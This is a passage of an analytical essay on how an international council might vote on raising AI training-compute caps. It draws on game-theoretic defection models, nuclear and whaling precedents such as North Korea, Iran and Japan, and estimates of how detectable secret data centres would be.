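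Copying the Sanhedrin's rule exactly would be unwise, since A could arrange for a friendly state to cast a token no. The council could instead ask outside experts to recheck the evidence whenever states unanimously approve a high-risk run. It could also stop using a single vote to settle both how dangerous a run is and how much danger is acceptable. Experts would estimate the chance of a disaster, and states would decide how much risk to accept, preferably before they knew whose company would make the next request. States would then fight over which experts to choose, but they would have to defend their preferences about risk openly.

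### Testing governments' judgment

Before any council exists, researchers could measure how well governments judge AI safety by giving technical teams from several countries the same 100 safety cases, half of them for models with a known or deliberately planted danger. This would show how often each team was right and whether the teams missed the same dangers. If five teams were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, all five would miss the same danger in about 1 in 400 flawed cases. If all five missed it in 5 of the 50 flawed cases, a unanimous yes would offer much less protection than the simple theorem suggests.

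The researchers could then label each safety case as an American company's for half the teams and as a Chinese company's for the other half. If American and Chinese teams gave nearly the same verdicts under either label, votes based on their advice could reasonably count as evidence about safety. If each approved models labeled as its own country's far more often, the council would have to treat those votes as expressions of national interest.

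Technical teams may be more impartial than the ministers they advise, so governments would also need to let their teams record verdicts before official votes. Votes in bodies such as Codex could help too, especially those where expert advice went against a state's commercial interest or its ally's position, because a state following the evidence would then vote differently from one following its interests. If governments usually followed the experts in such cases, that would support using a vote to judge safety. If they rarely did, the council would do better to let inspectors estimate the risk and to vote on how much of it to accept.

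## Whether blocked or outvoted states leave or build in secret

A vote on scale-up protects people only if the losing side accepts the result. When the council refuses a larger training run, the state that wanted to build can train the model in secret or withdraw from the agreement. When the council approves a run, the states that consider it too dangerous can resist only by imposing sanctions, leaving the agreement or threatening to sabotage the project.

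A stricter voting rule blocks builders more often and leaves cautious states outvoted less often. Suppose state A in the five-member council always votes for its own run, which is safe, and the other four states each have a 70% chance of recognising that it is safe. The council would refuse the run 8% of the time if approval took three votes, 35% if it took four and 76% if it took all five.

### When cheating pays for a refused builder

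Aarne and Petrie, whose chip-based voting schemes are described earlier, also give a simple model of when two powers would keep to an AI agreement. Each can comply or secretly cheat. If one catches the other cheating, both abandon the limits and race.

The model has four quantities. U(C) is the value of staying in the agreement, which they set at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, and P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to cheat wins, if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race is worth zero, and so is a catastrophe. Staying is better when

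U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < U(C).

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The expected value of cheating is then 1.35 times the cheater's chance of winning, so cheating is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 74%. If inspectors catch violations quickly, it should stay close to 50%.

Setting the value of staying at 1 assumes an agreement that treats both sides about equally. A builder that expects the council to keep refusing its runs would value membership less. If that value fell to, say, 0.8, a 59% chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

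| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Winning chance that makes cheating pay, if staying is worth 1 | The same, if staying is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 59% |
| 1.5 | One in three | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | One in three | 75% | 60% |

A refused builder that values winning, U(W), at 2 and cooperating, U(C), at 1, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, would cheat even if it expected to be slightly more likely to lose than to win. Greater fear of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive, and once P(doom) exceeds 1 − U(C)/U(W), cheating is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U(W), which matches their own condition only when U(W) is exactly 2.) The other members could also make staying more attractive. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could offer concessions to the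 leader, and the same would work for a builder whose run the council had refused.

The model treats losing to a rival and dying in a disaster as equally bad, but most governments would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.2, the 74% threshold would fall to 70% and the 59% threshold to 53%. In the model, cheating is also all or nothing, and any detected violation ends the agreement. A real council would see a range of suspicious behaviour, starting with a refused inspection, and could respond to a small violation without giving up its own limits. Nobody can measure the model's inputs well. Aarne and Petrie based their 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

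If states enforce the cap through inspections, each keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, so the race could start very suddenly if the agreement broke down. If the chips themselves enforce the cap, cheating is harder, but a state that found a way around the controls would have a bigger advantage because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

### Obeying a vote without outside enforcement

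*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), by Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, models organisations that vote repeatedly and have no outside authority to make member states obey. In the model, majority rule lasts only if a member that loses a vote still expects to gain more from future cooperation than from refusing to comply.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let c be the cost of obeying one unwelcome decision, g the member's average yearly gain from belonging, and δ the weight it puts on next year compared with this year. The member obeys if

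c < g × δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose state A would lose 30 by obeying a refusal, and gains 5 a year from the council, mainly because the cap also restrains B. If A's discount factor δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 45 and A obeys. If δ is 0.8, it is worth only 20 and A goes ahead with the run. A patient government may also stop obeying if it is refused too often. If repeated refusals cut A's yearly gain to 3, future cooperation is worth only 27 even when δ is 0.9, which is less than the 30 A would lose by obeying.

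In the main version of Maggi and Morelli's model, majority rule works when states are patient enough. When they aren't, unanimity is the best rule that can last, because no state has to take part in something it voted against. This helps explain why so many international organisations accept the delays that unanimity causes.

That conclusion doesn't apply to raising a cap. In that model, states that fail to agree take no joint action, so no state has to do anything it doesn't want to do. If an AI council fails to agree on raising a cap, state A still has to hold back. Under an asymmetric veto, a builder must therefore obey a single objector, which is harder to sustain than obeying a majority. Unanimity would be self-enforcing only for setting the first cap or lowering it, since no builder would then face a limit it had opposed.

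AI may also make future cooperation worth less. If A expected one successful run to give it a permanent lead, it would have little reason to care about losing its place in later votes.

### Sabotage as an informal veto

A cautious state that loses a vote has different options. If C were outvoted, it could stop selling chips to A, which might hurt A more than C's vote did. D and E would gain little by leaving, because the run would go ahead and they would lose access to the inspectors' findings. B's departure would be more serious because B could then exceed the cap itself, so approving A's run over B's objection might lead to two dangerous runs instead of one.

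B could also attack the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres, and this threat should make states hesitate to try. If they are right, any state able to wreck a training run has a kind of veto whether or not the treaty grants one, though they are not proposing a voting rule.

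Unlike a formal veto, an attack on a training run exposes the state that uses it to retaliation. Suppose state B expects a catastrophe to do it 1,000 units of harm and retaliation to do it 40, and an attack would have a 60% chance of stopping the run. Attacking makes sense only if B puts the chance of catastrophe above about 6.7%, because 0.6 × 1,000 × 6.7% is about 40. B would have no reason to attack over a small risk or to win a trade concession, whereas it might use a formal veto for either. But B would be acting on its own estimate and might attack a safe run that it had misunderstood.

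Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme suggest that sabotage can delay a determined government without stopping it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the start of 2010. Iran replaced them within about a year. After an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% purity, its highest level until then. AI developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they might lose only a few days' work to an attack they noticed quickly, unless it destroyed the chips.

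Giving B a formal veto would remove its reason to attack, but the council would then reward states for being able to make threats. D and E might have the same fears as B but no way to act on them.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea is the best-known example of a state that left an agreement and built what the agreement prohibited. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons, but IAEA inspections did not begin until 1992. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. On 25 February 1993, the IAEA's Board of Governors called for access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

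On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with four abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea had already given the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the notice expired. In 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

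That agreement broke down after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Board called for their return on 6 January 2003, without a vote. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and that only one day of the notice period remained, because it had served the rest in 1993. On 12 February the Board again reported it to the Security Council, by 31 votes to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

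North Korea announced each withdrawal within about two weeks of a demand from the IAEA Board, so the demands probably influenced the timing. They can't have caused its undeclared plutonium work, which came before the first demand. The Soviet Union was also already working on a bomb when other countries outvoted it over the Baruch Plan. Both governments appear to have decided to build a bomb first, then rejected international control when it interfered.

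The notice period would be a greater weakness in an AI agreement than in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea needed more than three years after leaving the treaty to test a weapon, whereas a developer with enough chips can train a frontier model in a few months. The MIRI draft tries to stop a departing state from doing this by requiring it to give up its large chip clusters, though a state leaving in order to use them would probably refuse.

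### Twenty-one years of votes on Iran

Iran has stayed in the NPT despite losing many votes on the IAEA Board. The main votes since 2005 are listed below, with what Iran did afterwards.

| Date of Board vote | For, against, abstaining | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 (non-compliance) | 22, 1, 12 | Broke IAEA seals in January to restart enrichment research |
| 4 February 2006 (report to the Security Council) | 27, 3, 5 | Ended voluntary short-notice inspections and resumed enrichment |
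| 27 November 2009 | 25, 3, 6 | Announced ten more enrichment plants |
| 18 November 2011 | 32, 2, 1 | Began enrichment at the underground Fordow plant |
| 13 September 2012 | 31, 1, 3 | Finished installing centrifuges at Fordow |
| 19 June 2020 | 25, 2, 7 | Agreed in August to open two disputed sites |
| 8 June 2022 | 30, 2, 3 | Removed 27 monitoring cameras |
| 17 November 2022 | 26, 2, 5 | Began enriching to 60% at Fordow |
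| 5 June 2024 | 20, 2, 12 | Installed more centrifuges |
| 21 November 2024 | 19, 3, 12 | Sharply increased its output of 60% uranium |
| 12 June 2025 (non-compliance) | 19, 3, 11 | Announced a new enrichment plant |
| 20 November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Ended an inspection agreement made in September |
| 10 June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Continued to keep inspectors out of bombed sites |
| 9 September 2026 (report to the Security Council) | 23, 3, 8 | Offered inspections only as part of a wider deal |

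Iran became more cooperative after only one of these votes, in 2020. After the others, it usually reduced inspections or expanded enrichment, often describing this as a response to the Board. But it had concealed nuclear work long before 2005. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, and Western officials suspect that Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026).

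Some of Iran's largest steps away from inspection had other causes. In February 2021 it ended short-notice inspections for a second time, under a law its parliament passed days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. Iran was also responding to American sanctions, which the United States reimposed after leaving the nuclear agreement in 2018.

War has damaged inspections more than any vote has. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which the IAEA considers enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that it is unclear how much survived. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the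 enrichment plants, but left inspectors knowing much less about the most dangerous material. An attack on an AI data centre could have a similar result if the builder moved its remaining chips and model to a secret site.

Iran's mission to the IAEA dismissed the September 2026 referral as a "political resolution" and pointed out that the Board had adopted it without consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China can veto new measures.

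On 20 September, 11 days after the vote, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV. They were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November the Russian news agency RIA Novosti quoted the head of a parliamentary committee as saying that several such bills were ready and awaiting a decision by Iran's authorities.

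Inspectors have still not regained access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked for access at a Security Council meeting in October, and that nuclear sites had been attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while facing military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). It has also not let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported on 19 November that the only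 inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

Iran's case is discouraging about whether an AI council could persuade the states it outvotes, but less so about whether they would leave. Losing votes rarely made Iran more open, yet it stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades after the first loss, and for most of that time inspectors could measure its declared uranium. However, the IAEA Board was deciding whether Iran had broken existing rules, while an AI council would be deciding whether to permit a training run. A state refused permission might be less hostile than Iran because it had asked first, or more hostile if it believed its run was safe.

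### Japan and the whaling commission

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission is much more clearly linked to losing votes. On 23 July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the decision by 1990. But raising the limits again required a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries never had, so the commercial limits have stayed at zero.

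The International Whaling Commission's rules let any member escape a new limit by objecting in time. Norway objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then kept catching whales under an exemption for scientific research. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for that exemption.

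On 14 September 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27, with two abstentions, to reject a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced on 26 December that it would leave. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers began commercial hunting the next day.

Japan whaled openly and argued its case for more than thirty years. It left the International Whaling Commission within four months of a decisive defeat, partly because of pressure from politicians with whaling constituencies. After leaving, it still limited its hunting. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic, where it had planned to take 333 minke whales a year, and set a quota of 227 whales in its own waters for the rest of 2019. Demand for whale meat was low, whereas a builder that left an AI council would probably have much stronger commercial and military reasons to expand.

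Norway's case shows that a right to opt out can keep a dissatisfied state in an organisation. Such a right would be a poor solution for an AI cap, because the states most likely to use it would be the ones the cap was meant to restrain.

The Soviet Union committed the worst secret violation of whaling rules while remaining a member of the whaling commission. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported between 1948 and 1979. The fleets were trying to meet production targets, and for most of the period they carried no international observers. The cheating largely ended after governments began exchanging observers in 1972, which suggests that inspection mattered more than whether the Soviet Union had won or lost votes.

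### How often states withdraw

States leave international organisations less often than famous withdrawals suggest. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year across all the organisations (*Hello, Goodbye: When Do States Withdraw from International Organizations?*, 2019). That average may understate the current risk, since the United States alone announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies.

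Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states' withdrawals from international organisations were linked more closely to geopolitical factors than to nationalist governments. These factors included how far a state's preferences differed from other members', whether others had already left, and how much power the state had within the organisation.

Their results support some of the worries about outvoting a builder. A state whose preferences differ from the majority's will probably lose more votes, and the departure of one builder could lead others to follow. But differing preferences could also make a state leave an organisation that never outvoted it. A low average rate of withdrawal is only mildly reassuring, because most organisations require much less of their members than giving up a powerful technology. The statistics also count only open departures, so they would miss secret violations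 like those of the Soviet whaling fleets.

### How large a secret project could be

A builder's temptation to cheat depends on its chance of being caught. Satellites are the main way to find an unknown data centre, and they work best on big ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, analysts could find most undisguised sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such sites draw about 10 megawatts and have large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

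The cap determines whether a small site is dangerous. The MIRI researchers' figure for 16 H100s is about 10^22 operations a week. If larger hidden clusters ran at the same rate per chip, they would need the following times to reach two of the proposed caps.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 weeks | About 300 years |
| 1,000 | 11 days | About 31 years |
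| 10,000 | 1 day | About 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 16 weeks |

A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent more dangerous systems than a cap of 10^27 if everyone obeyed it, but a cheater could break it with a shipping container of chips, given enough time. Breaking the 10^27 cap within a year would take over 30,000 chips. Better algorithms would slowly erode the higher cap's advantage.

A data centre that a government tried to hide could be harder to find than these estimates suggest. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which some naval reactors could supply without using the public grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)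 warns that underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites would be hard to find with imagery. It also notes that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters.

Tracking chips may be more promising. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving perhaps around a million unaccounted for. A government that controlled a good share of those could still run a very large secret project. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make them, so states that started tracking production early would have fewer missing chips to find later.

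A secret project that satellites miss would still need engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom could inform an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. When MIRI's technical governance team responds to the objection that countries would cheat, it relies on a combination of sources, including whistleblowers, supplier audits and power analysis. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, some aimed at covert projects.

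Inspectors would find it easier to catch cheating at a data centre they already knew about than at one they didn't. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in simulations that an external power meter would catch most hidden training at a known site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

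The defection model gives a rough idea of how good detection would have to be. Suppose a cheater has a 50% chance of winning the race if caught during its run and an 80% chance if it finishes undetected. In the main example, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 74%, so the cheater would need about an 80% chance of finishing undetected. After a lasting refusal, the threshold is 59%, and the cheater would need only a 31% chance of finishing undetected. For a 16-week run on 100,000 hidden chips, inspectors could deter cheating in the main example with about a 5% chance of detecting the run each month, but they would need about a 25% chance after a lasting refusal. A council that often refused runs would therefore need much better detection than one that rarely did.

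Governments would still have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. War on the Rocks compares this to the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three, though neither number came from seismologists. The two sides left underground tests out of the treaty. If the United States and China had the same disagreement over AI, they could set a cap high enough to monitor with the inspections both would accept.

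### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could learn more about whether losing a vote causes defection by comparing states that narrowly lost with states that narrowly won. Many organisations have decided quotas, trade bans or safety limits by a few votes, and states on either side of such a vote should otherwise be similar. If the losers later broke the rules or left much more often, the vote itself was probably a cause. If the difference was small, the states' earlier interests would better explain any defection. Researchers would need later audits or opened archives to count secret violations, since a study based on official reports would have missed the secret Soviet whaling.

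Researchers should also establish when each secret programme began. A government that started building before a refusal might have cheated under any voting rule, so better detection would reduce cheating more than a lower voting threshold would. If governments usually started only after several refusals, a council could reduce cheating by explaining its refusals, setting a date to reconsider them and compensating builders that waited.

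Governments could test whether they can detect secret clusters. The United States, for example, could hide idle clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips on its own territory and ask an allied intelligence service to find them, using only the access a treaty would allow. If the ally found the largest cluster within weeks but missed the 10,000-chip one for a year, governments might be able to enforce a training cap of 10^27 operations but not one of 10^24. If it missed the largest one too, a state that had been denied approval could reasonably expect to finish a forbidden training run before anyone noticed.
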